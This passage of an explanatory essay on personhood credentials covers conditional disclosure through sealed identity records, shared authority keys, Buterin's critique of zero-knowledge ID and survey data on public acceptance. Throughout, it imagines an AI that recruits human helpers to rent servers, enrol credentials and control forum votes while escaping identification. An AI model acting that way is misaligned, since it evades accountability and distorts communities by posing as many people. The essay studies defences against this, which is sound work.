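Pseudonyms that nobody can link to a name protect paid helpers as well as dissidents. If a paid helper uses one to rent a server for an AI, no court can find out whom to prosecute. To hold her accountable, someone must be able to connect the pseudonym to her name, which the design is meant to prevent.

Conditional disclosure, of which Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's anonymity revocation is an early example, is an attempt to have both. A named authority can open a sealed record of who the holder is. For a server rental, it could work like this:

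1. At enrolment the issuer includes her legal name in the signed credential, which stays on her phone.
2. When she rents the server, her phone encrypts the name so that only the authority's private key can decrypt it, and sends the result to the hosting company.
3. The phone adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted text contains the name in a valid credential. Without this step she could seal up a false name.
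4. If someone uses the server for an attack, the police take the sealed name to the authority, which decides whether the agreed conditions apply and opens it.

The mathematics ensures that the sealed record contains the right name, but it doesn't limit when the authority can open the record. The same key opens every record sealed with it, including years-old ones, and a new government could inherit that key when it takes office.

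This makes it crucial which authority holds the key. The hosting company is a poor choice because it could identify any customer it chose. The issuer already knows its holders' names, but giving it the key would let it and the hosting company identify a customer together, which Adler and colleagues' definition rules out. A court has better procedures and some independence, at least in countries where judges can safely refuse a request.

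Several bodies could share the power to open a record. Suppose five each hold a piece of the key and any three can open a record together. If each has a 10% chance of abusing its position, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. Five bodies in one country may not be independent, because one law could compel them all. Under the US government's plan for the Clipper chip, a 1993 device for encrypting telephone calls, two agencies would each hold half of every key, but both belonged to the executive branch. Hardly anyone outside government wanted phones that used the chip. Bodies in different countries would be harder to coerce but slower to respond to a real attack.

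A record of every name the authority opens would help expose abuse. Larkin and DiResta describe a similar system in Estonia, a "data tracker" that lets citizens see who has looked at their personal data, when and why. People whose names were opened could receive a notice after the investigation ended.

Among willing helpers, conditional disclosure would mainly affect those who work for money. It would make them punishable without giving every company their names, but a helper would remain anonymous unless someone suspected that particular rental. Conditional disclosure adds nothing at the DNA firm, which already knows its customer. On an ordinary forum, a body that can unmask any member seems more dangerous than the 120 accounts. The best use is probably for services in between, such as renting a lot of computing power, where customers have some claim to privacy and a single misuse could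 be serious.

Buterin doubts that even a perfectly unlinkable credential protects people enough. In a June 2025 essay, *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* ("ZK" means zero-knowledge), he argues that strict one-per-person rules stop people from keeping several separate accounts at the same service. They also make people easier to coerce, because a government or an employer could force someone to hand over her secret key and then see everything she had done. In the small-number example, anyone who learns that her key is 7 can work out that she is 13 at the forum and 2 at the DNA firm, and can do the same for every other service, without involving an authority or meeting any legal condition.

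Buterin prefers a mixture of identity systems, none of which comes close to covering everybody, so that people can get a second or third identity with some effort. An AI's helpers could do the same. Yet in the 2023 essay he also warned that a world without any proof of personhood would probably fall back on central identity systems, money and small closed communities. The two essays are consistent, because he wants proof of personhood to exist but to leave room for a few extra identities. An AI with willing helpers can already get past any such system, so letting each honest person have a few extra accounts would not weaken security much.

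### What people say they would accept

Americans' willingness to use personhood credentials depends heavily on what the credentials are for. DiResta and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed Americans in November 2025. According to DiResta's essay, more than three-quarters were willing to use credentials when dealing with financial or medical services, but only about a quarter would do so on social media.

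Ide and Sharma's *Verifying Humanness* suggests some reasons, based on interviews and design sessions about personhood credentials with 27 people. Most participants trusted governments most as issuers, followed by non-profit organisations, and trusted unsupervised private companies least. But for social media, many preferred a private company under some oversight. One participant objected to "another layer of surveillance just to log into Instagram." Another trusted banks because federal agencies monitor them. The group is too small to show how common these views are, but the comments suggest that people care about who supervises an issuer at least as much as about its technology.

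Age checks are a useful comparison because some countries already require them. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites a British poll in which large majorities supported checks in principle, but only 37% would show proof of age to use social media and 19% to use a dating app. In an Australian survey, fewer than 5% of adults fully trusted platforms to store their information securely. Some respondents to another survey foresaw the problem of willing helpers, expecting young people to borrow their parents' credentials.

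People's answers to a poll may not predict what they do. Larkin and DiResta's earlier study of seven national systems found that people often adopt digital IDs because they need them for essential services. A large social network could probably get most of its users to enrol by threatening to close their accounts. That would raise enrolment without winning anyone's consent, and Stanley objects to this kind of practical compulsion.

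Banks and clinics already know their customers' names, so a new credential there would reduce people's privacy only slightly. It would also add little protection against a person who helps an AI under her own name. On social media, a limit on accounts would do much more to stop an AI from posing as many people, but most people say they don't want one there.

A forum that respects this reluctance could let everybody post but count only verified members' votes. If a quarter of its 10,000 human members enrolled, an AI with forty helpers would control 120 of 2,620 votes, or 4.6%. If they all enrolled, it would control 1.2%. The AI's helpers would enrol in either case, so each honest member who stays out slightly increases the AI's share of the vote.
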